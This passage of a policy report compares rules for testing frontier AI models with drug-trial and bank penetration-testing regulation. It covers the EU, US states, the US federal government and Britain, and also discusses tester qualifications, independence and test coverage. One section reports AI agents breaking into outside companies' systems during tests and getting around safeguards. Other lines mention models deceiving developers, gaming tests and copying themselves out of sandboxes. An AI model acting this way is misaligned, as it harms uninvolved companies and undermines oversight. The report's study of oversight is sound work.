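The office has also opened a confidential channel for employees who want to report violations and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. An employee might know that a red team ran out of time or that managers cut a bad result, facts that might not appear in a model report.

### High-risk systems have to wait

A separate part of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Developers will have to test these systems before release against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and protect them against attacks such as corrupting the training data. For most listed uses, developers will check their own compliance. The closest the Act comes to approval before sale is its requirement that an outside body assess some biometric systems and some products that contain AI, such as certain medical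 devices.

None of that applies yet, because the EU has postponed the main requirements to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. A bank could therefore buy a loan-scoring system today whose developer has no duty under these rules to test it, even if the system is built on a large general-purpose model that its own developer must test. Testing the underlying model for help with bioweapons would reveal little about whether the loan-scoring system wrongly rejects applicants.

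### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

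When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarizing its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far it involved outside evaluators. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, explains that AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to be confident about which rules would work, so California lets companies design their own safety practices and makes them disclose evidence that can inform later laws.

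SB 53 requires a company to follow its own published framework but does not prescribe any particular test. If a developer's framework says that biologists will spend two weeks attacking each new model, the developer breaks the law by skipping this to meet a launch date. A rival that promised only a day of automated attacks would comply by running them. Developers therefore have a reason to promise less, though publication discourages this because customers, journalists and legislators can compare the frameworks and ask why one promises so little testing.

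New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same pattern. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, will oversee it. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. Illinois's SB 315 also builds on California's approach and adds an outside audit.

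| | EU (Code of Practice) | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office | Public | Public |
| Report on a new model | To the AI Office, usually by release | Public by release | Public by release |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

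Under EU law, the regulator gets more information than the public does, while the state laws rely mainly on publication. A regulator can read details that would be dangerous to publish, such as the prompts that got a model to explain how to make a toxin. Publishing a summary lets many more experts look for gaps in the testing, but the summary may leave out details they need to find them.

California's 15-day reporting limit matches the one for most serious, unexpected reactions in drug trials, but the triggers differ. A drug sponsor must report a suspected reaction that put even one volunteer in hospital. SB 53 mainly covers incidents that have already caused death or injury, plus a few warning signs, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. As a result, regulators could fail to learn of many near misses. The Carnegie report says California will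 need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen the pool of organizations able to evaluate models.

### The US government's voluntary tests

At the federal level, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to create a classified set of tests for AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".

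A developer can first ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If the model does, the developer can give agencies access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The 30 days come before the partners get the model, so agencies may see it well before the public does.

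All of this is voluntary. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for new models. The order would give the NSA no power to delay a launch, even if it found that the model could break into power stations. The FDA, by contrast, reviews proposed human trials for 30 days before they begin and can stop them.

The government finished designing the tests by its August deadline. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that officials gave no immediate details of the measures they would use or how they would report the results. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House still hadn't published the framework on September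 10.

There is good reason to keep some of this secret, because developers could train a model to do well or badly on tests they had seen, and hackers might learn from the tests. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests are any good. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It recommends bringing in government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. This would add time and cost, but a second opinion is most useful for classified tests because academics and rival companies can't review them.

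The order has a narrower focus than the EU's rules. A model with weak hacking skills could give excellent advice on making a pathogen without counting as a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, officials might define the covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. By comparison, a test attack on a European bank lasts at least 12 weeks.

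### An export rule that stopped two models

The US government can still block a release by other means. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce required export licences before Anthropic could offer its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on July 1, according to the University of Surrey.

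Export control gave the government a veto over the models, but gave companies nothing like the FDA's list of deficiencies to fix. Export law is designed to control who gets a technology, and does not specify which tests an AI developer should run or what results would be good enough. The threat of a ban could also discourage developers from volunteering for the cyber tests, if they feared that a high score would lead to a licence requirement.

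### NIST's red-teaming guidance

The previous administration had planned a bigger role for red-teaming. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, directed NIST to write red-teaming guidelines for AI developers. It also used the Defense Production Act to make companies report the results of their red-team tests on the largest models. This was a duty to disclose rather than to test, much like the one in SB 53, except that the disclosures went to the government.

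In July 2024, NIST published a final guide to the risks of generative AI and a draft on preventing the misuse of powerful models. The guide describes several kinds of red team, including groups of ordinary users, specialists, and people working with AI tools. It advises developers to analyze red-teaming results before basing decisions on them. NIST issued a second draft of the misuse document in January 2025. A few days later, President Trump rescinded the 2023 order, ending its instruction to write guidelines and its duty to report.

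The guide to generative AI remained available, but it had always been voluntary. NIST has since worked on other kinds of tests, and in January 2026 it released a draft on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can score. Benchmarks are cheaper to repeat and easier to compare than red-teaming, but they are less likely to find unexpected failures, because a person attacking a model can change tactics after each answer.

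NIST's guidance may have some legal effect through state law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they take account of national standards. If a company says it follows the NIST guide, California could hold it to that statement. A company could also follow only part of the guide, because SB 53 does not require full adoption.

NIST made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not include every leading developer or require anyone to publish the test results. Federal law currently lets companies decide whether to evaluate models before release, though some members of Congress have proposed making evaluation compulsory for certain models.

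### Britain: expert testers without a right of access

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the strongest government teams for testing AI, with more than 100 technical specialists, but no law requires developers to give it access to their models. It gets early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others under voluntary agreements, as Sandle reported in August 2026.

The weakness of that arrangement became clear the following month. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in a written statement on October 12 that Britain had been working with both companies and the US government to keep its pre-release access (*Artificial Intelligence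 Policy*, Narayan, 2026). He confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models and named one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Access depends on the US government as well as the developer. The government has its own tests and its own interest in who sees a powerful American model first, so a British tester could lose access even if the developer were happy to cooperate.

Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for firmer rules in November. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's approach, including no legal power to access models, no requirement for safety evidence before release and no power to stop a release. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not settle what happens when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It suggested a legal duty on developers to prevent harm,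 alongside other laws and an international agreement.

The government opposes making testing a legal duty. On December 6, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it legislated alone. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reports that Reynolds also thought compulsory independent testing before release would be counterproductive. Officials fear that the institute could lose the early access it has now if a regulator is created.

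Reynolds's argument is partly persuasive for a country of Britain's size. Developers would lose far more customers by leaving the EU, so they have a stronger reason to accept its rules. The events of September weaken the argument, because Britain nearly lost access to new models without having passed any law. Reynolds also doesn't separate two kinds of loss. Companies could stop giving models to the institute before release, or they could stop selling them in Britain, which would cost them revenue. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, says that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in the country.

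Ministers haven't ruled out all regulation. Narayan (2026) told Byrne in a September letter that the government was still considering the full range of interventions. A week before the BBC interview, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement to let independent experts check whether developers were managing the risks. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would pursue the agreement when it chairs the G20 in 2027. It also offered developers the institute's help with independent evaluations, which they can decline.

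## Who may test, and who vouches for them

US drug law lets any suitably trained scientist or doctor run a study, and the FDA can later bar those who break the rules. EU law requires testers who attack a bank's live systems to first prove years of experience and to hold accreditation or follow a code of conduct. AI developers usually decide for themselves whether their testers are qualified, although some American lawmakers want the government to license the outsiders who check the developers.

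### Laboratories without a licence

The FDA does not license or certify the laboratories that test drugs on animals. A sponsor can use its own laboratory or hire a contractor, and neither needs the agency's permission to begin a study. Both must follow the Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules in Part 58 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

Every GLP study has a study director, a scientist responsible for the staff's work on the study and for the interpretation of the results in the report. Part 58 requires the director to have suitable education, training or experience, but doesn't specify a degree or a number of years. Putting one named person in charge makes it harder for anyone to blame a missing result on a colleague.

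A quality assurance unit monitors the study, and its members cannot help direct or conduct it. They inspect the work while it is under way, report problems to the laboratory's managers, compare the final report with the raw data and sign a statement listing the dates of their inspections. They usually work for the same laboratory as the scientists, so they are not independent of the business that profits from the study.

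The unit checks whether the staff followed the study plan and the rules, not whether the plan was good. A thalidomide study in mice could have had an excellent director and a clean inspection record, and the drug would still have looked harmless to embryos.

The FDA inspects laboratories and can disqualify them, which lets it refuse to consider their studies. Before disqualifying a laboratory, it must find that the laboratory broke the rules, that the violations undermined the validity of its studies, and that milder measures, such as rejecting a single study, have not worked or probably would not. Because disqualification is a last resort, a mediocre laboratory can stay in business as long as sponsors keep hiring it.

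Many other countries check laboratories more routinely. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, decided in 1981 that its members must accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories followed GLP and the OECD's test guidelines. A 1989 decision added national monitoring programmes, in which government inspectors visit laboratories and audit their studies. Several non-members, including India and Brazil, have since joined the arrangement. European inspectors typically visit on a regular cycle and confirm in writing that a laboratory complies, so sponsors can look for this confirmation much as they would a licence.

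A Japanese regulator can therefore rely on a rat study from Germany without sending its own inspectors or asking the company to repeat the work. It can still conclude from the data that the product is too dangerous. The arrangement depends on countries first agreeing on methods. The OECD has a guideline for feeding a chemical to rats for 90 days, so inspectors in different countries can look for the same things. Inspectors of AI red teams would have no such guideline.

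### Doctors who run trials

For human trials, the sponsor chooses the doctors, whom the FDA calls clinical investigators. They must be "qualified by training and experience", and the sponsor is mainly responsible for judging whether they are. The FDA can put a first-phase trial on hold if it finds that the investigators named in the application are unqualified.

Before an investigator takes part in a drug trial, the sponsor must collect a CV and a signed Form FDA 1572. On the form, the investigator names the trial's clinics, laboratories and ethics board, and promises to follow the trial plan, personally supervise the work, obtain patients' informed consent, report harms and let the FDA inspect the records. A deliberately false statement on the form is a crime. The form is weak evidence of skill, but signing it makes it hard for an investigator to claim ignorance of the rules later.

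The FDA can disqualify an investigator who repeatedly or deliberately breaks those rules or submits false information. The investigator first gets a chance to explain and can ask for a hearing. A disqualified investigator can no longer run trials that support an application for any product the FDA regulates, and the agency publishes the names of those it disqualifies. It also reviews applications that used the investigator's data to see whether the remaining data still support the drug. If they don't, the FDA can withdraw an approval. Sponsors therefore have a strong commercial reason to choose investigators carefully, even though nobody gives them a list of approved ones.

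The weakness of disqualification is that patients may already have taken a drug in a badly run trial by the time the FDA acts. This is easier to accept in drug trials because an ethics board and the FDA review the plan beforehand.

### Minimum experience for attacking a bank

A clumsy test of a bank's live systems could stop millions of payments in an afternoon, so EU law requires testers to qualify in advance. Article 7 of the European Commission's regulation on threat-led penetration testing (TLPT) sets the following minimum requirements for an outside team.

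| Requirement | Attack team | Intelligence provider |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's experience | 5 years | 5 years |
| Other staff | At least 2 testers with 2 years each | At least 1 person with 2 years |
| Team's previous assignments, combined | 5 | 3 |
| References from previous assignments | 5 | 3 |
| Insurance against misconduct and negligence | Yes | Yes |

Both must also supply detailed CVs and copies of their certifications. The attackers need skills that include breaking into buildings, deceiving staff and writing software to exploit a flaw, as well as knowledge of the firm's business.

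The rules also bar a tester from working for an intelligence provider that is helping to defend the firm at the time, because news of the attack could leak. One company may supply both the intelligence and the attackers, but it must keep the two groups of staff separate. Otherwise the people who choose the attack scenarios could pick ones their colleagues already know how to carry out.

An official can check these minimums in an hour, which is their main advantage over "qualified by training and experience". But they measure length of experience, and a manager could spend five years attacking shopping websites without ever seeing a system that settles trades between banks. References have a similar limit, because a bank may recommend testers who gave it a flattering report as strongly as testers who found its worst flaws.

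The firm assesses the team against the criteria and sends the evidence to the authority before signing a contract. If the authority thinks the team falls short, the firm cannot hire it. The exception for firms that cannot find a qualified team covers every criterion in the table, but a firm that uses it must record how it has reduced the added risk. A shortage of testers could prevent a test without this exception, but the exception also makes the rule's strictness depend on how hard the authority makes firms look for a qualified team.

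### Accreditation, insiders and exams

The exception applies only to the Commission's list. A firm cannot use it to set aside the further requirements in Article 27 of the parent law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Testers must be "of the highest suitability and reputability", carry full insurance and provide an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage the risks of an attack. They must also either hold certification from an accreditation body in an EU country or "adhere to formal codes of conduct or ethical frameworks". A testing company could satisfy this accreditation clause by committing to a code, without anyone having examined its work.

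A firm can use its own staff as attackers if the authority approves, confirms that the firm has enough resources and is satisfied that it has avoided conflicts of interest. The intelligence provider must still come from outside. An internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom must have worked for the firm, or for its group's technology company, for the previous 12 months. They don't need a minimum number of years' experience in attacking systems, though the authority must take the criteria for outside attackers into account.

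Insiders know the systems, so they spend less of the 12 weeks learning them. But they may share the defenders' assumptions about which systems are safe, and a harsh report would embarrass people they work with. EU law therefore requires outsiders for every third test, and a mixed team counts as internal. A firm tested every three years could go up to nine years between fully external tests. The large banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly must always use outsiders.

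Private certifiers do much of the vouching. CREST, a non-profit organization founded in Britain in 2006, reviews testing companies' methods, staff vetting, protection of clients' data and handling of complaints, and requires them to commit to its code of conduct. It also examines individuals, with separate exams for the specialists who carry out simulated attacks and the managers who plan and control them. In practical exams, candidates must break into a network built by the examiners. Testing companies need CREST accreditation to take part in CBEST, the Bank of England's older scheme for simulated attacks.

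A practical exam is better evidence of skill than a CV, because the examiners know which flaws are in the network and can see who finds them. But candidates can learn what is on the exam beforehand. In August 2020, documents that appeared to come from NCC Group, a large British security company, turned up online with detailed notes on CREST's exams. Even an honest pass shows only that a tester can find flaws the examiners thought of.

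### Evaluators chosen by the developer

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is vaguer than the TLPT rules about testers' qualifications but more specific about what testers should receive. Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to every team that evaluates a model for systemic risks, whether or not the team works for the developer. A team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the relevant risk, so a test of whether a model helps people make bioweapons would need people who understand biology as well as people who understand language models.

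The appendix lists three "indicative" qualifications, any of which could be enough:

- a PhD, recognized publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk
- having designed a published test method for it that other experts have reviewed or that is widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is too new

These are examples rather than minimums, and the developer applies them. That flexibility makes sense because a 25-year-old without a doctorate may be one of the best people at getting past a model's safeguards, but it also means a developer could defend almost any plausible choice of tester.

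Good testers cannot do much with a few days and a heavily restricted model. The appendix therefore calls for adequate computing power, relevant information about the model and, where appropriate, access to its internal calculations and to the version with the fewest safeguards. For most risks and methods, it suggests at least 20 business days to design the tests, run them and analyse the results. That is four weeks, a third of the minimum for a simulated attack on a bank.

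Some developers were giving outsiders less time than that in late 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed developers about the longest period of continuous access they had given any external evaluator before a release. OpenAI reported two to three weeks, Google DeepMind three to five, and xAI more than five. Evaluators can do some preparation before access begins, so three weeks might still be enough for a 20-day project, but it leaves little time to rerun a test that went wrong. The same survey found no mention of external evaluators for Meta's Llama 4.

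Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators in addition to the developer's own teams. Independent means having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. The developer may not store or analyse their inputs or the model's outputs without their permission, because it could otherwise learn the test questions and train its next model to pass.

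The developer may go without outside testers if it searches early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and cannot find anyone qualified. This is one of two exceptions. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Banks have a similar exception, but a bank that cannot find qualified testers must find a less qualified team, while an AI developer may proceed without an outside team.

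The other case is a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. The developer must have no reason to expect new dangers, and the new model must score no higher than the old one on quick benchmarks of its general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor gains that do not materially add to the risk. This saves outsiders from repeating their tests on every small update. But a model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the older one, even if it never went through the Code's full assessment. A developer could therefore skip external testing of the new model even if no outsider had tested the old one.

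A financial authority can veto a bank's testers before testing begins, whereas the AI Office would normally learn who a developer's testers were from the model report, around the time of release.

### "Demonstrated competence" in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than any other state in specifying who may check an AI developer. From January 2028, its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance and does not have to test the model adversarially.

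The auditor must have "demonstrated competence". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that this includes experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by having hired such specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make any payment depend on the results.

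The law does not name anyone to decide whether an auditor is competent enough. The developer judges this first, and the state attorney general could later challenge that judgement in court. The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, told Illinois legislators in May that companies could not meet the bill's audit requirement because there were no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing the safety of frontier models. It said a company would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk a penalty of up to $3 million. It added that the bill provided no way to establish standards or auditors, so a later start date would not by itself solve the problem.

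NetChoice is right that AI safety has nothing like the rules for auditing a bank's books, but it goes too far in calling the job "impossible". Accountants already have standards for checking whether a company complied with a given set of requirements, including how to gather evidence and when to withhold a signature. An auditor could use these standards to establish whether a developer ran the tests it had promised. They would help little in judging whether the tests were any good, so for that the auditor would need the specialists that the law mentions.

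The later start date gives the market about 18 months from the signing of the law. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates at first, since financial auditors often lack AI expertise and AI researchers often lack auditing experience or independence from the developers. It suggests that firms that already audit cybersecurity could learn to audit AI developers by 2028. They now have a reason to try, because the law will require some of the world's richest companies to buy these audits.

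As a fallback, NetChoice proposed that Illinois first commission a study of whether the necessary auditors and standards could exist. Virginia's HB 797 similarly directs a state technology commission to recommend how to license AI auditors, and legislators could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. A study costs little and might prevent a bad licensing scheme, but it does not train auditors.

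### Registers and licences

California passed two laws in September 2026 that begin to provide what NetChoice said was missing. SB 813 creates a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that assess AI systems. According to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, a state agency will set requirements for these organizations' expertise, methods and independence, and convene working groups to identify safety standards.

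The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, auditors must register before carrying out any audit of AI controls required by state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires them to submit a description of their services, any certifications they hold and the standards they apply. It does not require an exam or a minimum number of years' experience, and the register must state that a listing is not an endorsement by California.

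AB 1405 is closer to the FDA's treatment of clinical investigators than to the TLPT rules. Auditors cannot assess their own work or seek a job with the client during the audit. People who had a major role in the matter under audit must wait 12 months after leaving the client before joining the audit team. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to respond. A team that only attacks models, without judging whether a company's controls comply with state law, would probably not need to register.

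Illinois will require audits a year before California's register has to open, and California's law on frontier developers does not require audits.

Proposals in Congress would go further and require verifiers to be licensed. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft Great American AI Act, which two House members released in June 2026, would have NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation certify the verification organizations that large developers must hire. IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that the draft would require audits twice a year and shield the verifiers from liability. That shield might attract auditors to a risky new business, but it would also remove one of their main reasons to be careful.

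The same members introduced a narrower bill in July. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a Commerce Department official would license verification organizations after examining their methods, staff qualifications and independence from the AI industry. Only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. That duty would begin a year after the official first licensed a verifier able to take on a client, so no developer would be in breach because there was no verifier to hire. This answers NetChoice better than a fixed date would. The bill would also require a separate compliance audit for a wider group of developers. That requirement copies the Illinois wording and would start a year after the bill became law, whether or not auditors were ready.

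The official would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete, or if it turned out that catastrophic risks from models it had verified were not adequately controlled. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, argues that licensing competing organizations lets their methods improve with the science instead of fixing one method in law.

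Verifiers are hard to judge by results, even though results are what the government cares about, because catastrophes are rare. A careless verifier could approve dangerous models for years before one of them caused a disaster, just as a small drug trial can miss a rare side effect. The official would need some other way to tell whether a verifier is good or has just been lucky.

The bill was still with a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). At least one company that the bill would cover supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

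### Who pays the tester

In all three fields, the firm under test usually chooses the testers and pays them.

| Tester | Who can object to the choice beforehand | Limits on money |
|---|---|---|
| Animal-testing laboratory (US) | Nobody | None specific to the fee |
| Clinical investigator (US) | The FDA, for some trials | Sponsor must disclose large interests |
| Bank attack team (EU) | The financial authority | No conflicts of interest |
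| External AI evaluator (EU Code) | Nobody | No financial dependence |
| AI compliance auditor (Illinois) | Nobody | No financial interest, and no payment tied to results |

The drug rules rely on disclosure, even for some arrangements that Illinois bans. A sponsor must tell the FDA if an investigator's pay depends on the outcome of the trial, if the investigator owns more than $50,000 of the sponsor's publicly traded shares, or if the sponsor has paid the investigator more than $25,000 on top of the costs of the trial. None of these automatically disqualifies the data, but the agency can inspect the investigator's work more closely or ask for another study.

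Neither approach stops auditors from wanting repeat business. An auditor on a flat fee has no stake in this year's result, but may still hope the developer will renew the contract next year, which a harsh report could put at risk.

Sponsors also pay for much of the FDA's work, through fees that now exceed $4 million for a typical new drug application. These fees worry critics of the agency, but a sponsor cannot seek U.S. approval from a more lenient one. Under the FRONTIER Act, an AI developer could choose its verifier, and verifiers might then compete on leniency as well as skill. Who chooses the tester may therefore matter more than who pays. One remedy would be for the regulator to assign verifiers and bill the developer.

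Some AI evaluators avoid the problem by taking no fee. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous autonomy, says it does not accept payment from developers for evaluations, and taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute. Both still depend on developers for access. In late 2025, OpenAI's outside testers needed the company's approval to publish what they had found before a release, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind paid its external evaluators, did not name them, and had its own experts review their findings and write the reports. Evaluators under either arrangement could do honest and skilful work, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they had.

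### When the test itself does damage

Testers can also cause the kind of harm that testing is meant to prevent. The TLPT rules cover this risk in detail because testers attack systems that customers are using. Before the attack, the firm's control team has to assess what would happen if a critical service failed or the testers corrupted its data, including the effects on other companies and the financial system. The authority can make the team reconsider if the precautions look inadequate.

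The testers may not deliberately interrupt a critical service, destroy equipment without permission or attack systems outside the agreed scope. Their tools need "kill switches" tied to the scope and end date of the test. Afterwards, they must remove any hidden entry points and malicious software they installed and securely delete the passwords they captured. The head of the control team can suspend the test if it threatens to cause serious disruption.

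Incidents in 2026 showed AI developers why such rules matter. During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. MLex (2026) reports that the agents got around safeguards and that OpenAI called its incidents a "warning shot". Anthropic disclosed that its models had also entered outside companies' systems during tests. It said the models had been told they were in a simulation but were then connected to the internet by mistake.

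The attackers in a bank test are people who have agreed to a scope and can lose their livelihoods if they ignore it, whereas the attacker in these AI tests was the model being tested. Requiring testers to have a code of conduct or five years' experience would not directly restrain the model, although experienced testers might be more likely to check the network connection. The closest thing to a direct restraint in the TLPT rules is the kill switch, which does not depend on the attacker's good behaviour.

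The EU's Code tells developers to use sandboxes (closed computing environments) to prevent unreleased models from copying themselves out. But its qualifications for external evaluators focus on expertise and secrecy, and do not include insurance or experience of containing an attack. An AI version of the TLPT rules could require testers to show before a dangerous test that the model cannot reach outside systems, and to carry insurance in case it does. A bank knows that a simulated attack is coming and has vetted the testers, whereas the companies that the AI models broke into had not agreed to take part.

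## How regulators decide a drug or bank model was tested enough

Coverage is the share of a product's possible failures that its tests could have revealed. It depends on which kinds of failure the testers looked for and how many cases they examined. A trial of 100,000 people would reveal nothing about birth defects if none of them became pregnant, and a careful study of 20 pregnancies would probably miss a defect that the drug causes once in 500.

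Drug regulators use a standard set of studies to cover the different kinds of failure, and they recommend how many patients should try a new medicine intended for long-term use. Bank supervisors count how often in a year losses exceed a model's estimates. US supervisors also test the largest banks against a hypothetical recession, because an ordinary year may not expose the worst flaws.

### The standard drug safety studies

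The studies come from guidelines of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies from the US, Europe, Japan and elsewhere agree on common rules. The ICH guideline on non-clinical testing covers these main kinds of harm:

| Kind of harm | Typical study |
|---|---|
| Disturbed organ function | Give animals a dose and measure effects on the heart, breathing and nervous system |
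| Organ damage | Give two species repeated doses, then examine their tissues |
| Genetic damage | Expose bacteria and mammalian cells to the drug, and look for broken chromosomes in treated animals |
| Harm to reproduction | Dose animals before mating and during pregnancy, then examine the offspring |
| Cancer | Dose rats or mice for months or years and count the tumours |

The length of the repeated-dose studies depends on how long people will take the drug. For a treatment of up to two weeks, one month in each species is enough, according to EUPATI's *Non-clinical requirements before first-in-human studies*, a guide for patients. For a treatment of more than three months, sponsors need six months of data in rodents and nine in the other species, although the EU accepts six months for both.

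Sponsors generally need cancer studies only if patients will take the drug for six months or more, or if something about the drug causes special concern. The traditional rat study lasts two years, most of a rat's life. It substitutes for evidence that human trials could not provide in time, because a tumour may take decades to appear in a person.

This set covers harms that scientists already know drugs can cause and have some way to measure. Some Parkinson's drugs make a minority of patients gamble compulsively, an effect that would go unnoticed in rats. Doctors recognized it only after the drugs had been on sale for years.

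How a drug works affects which studies it needs. If it suppresses the immune system, researchers look harder for infections and tumours. If it acts on the brain, they may check whether rats will press a lever to get more of it, as rats do for cocaine. Antibodies are unlikely to react with DNA, so their sponsors usually skip the tests for genetic damage. Sponsors of most new drugs also look for a dangerous disturbance of heart rhythm, often in a study with a positive control, a drug already known to have a small effect.

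This reasoning depends on how well scientists understand the drug. They did not identify the main protein that thalidomide binds to until 2010, so nobody in the 1950s could have used its mechanism to choose which animals to test.

### 1,500 patients and the rule of three

ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995), known as E1, is the main guideline on how many patients should take a drug in testing. It covers drugs that people take for more than six months for non-life-threatening conditions, such as mild high blood pressure. The last column below applies the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on a harm's true rate at about 3/*n* when none of *n* patients suffers it.

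| Time on the drug | Patients | Highest likely rate of a harm that nobody suffered |
|---|---|---|
| Any length | About 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| Six months | 300 to 600 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 |
| One year | 100 | 1 in 33 |

The rule is a good approximation even for the smallest group in the table. For 100 patients, the exact answer is 2.95%, and ICH uses 3%.

An upper limit of one in 500 is high for a drug that millions of healthy-looking people may take for years. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing at least one case among 1,500 patients is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰⁰, which falls quickly as the harm becomes rarer:

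| True rate of the harm | Chance of at least one case in the trials | People harmed per million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 95% | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5% | 10 |

A reaction that affects one person in 10,000 would therefore go undetected in about six out of seven test programmes of this size. The sponsor would need about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. ICH acknowledges this limit and does not expect trials to characterize harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

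Even these figures are optimistic for common illnesses, because they apply only if a single case is enough to raise suspicion about the drug. One case of liver failure in a healthy 30-year-old might be enough, but older patients have heart attacks whether or not they take a new drug. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack in a year anyway, and the drug doubles that to 2%. By a standard calculation, the sponsor would need roughly 2,300 patients on the drug and 2,300 on a placebo to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A programme that met the E1 numbers could easily miss this increase, which amounts to one extra heart attack a year for every 100 people treated.

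The patient numbers also depend on when harms appear. ICH admitted that the evidence on timing was incomplete, but reasoned that most side effects begin within the first few months of treatment. Only 100 patients therefore need to take the drug for a full year. If an injury begins after ten months and affects one patient in 100, there is a 37% chance that none of those 100 will have it.

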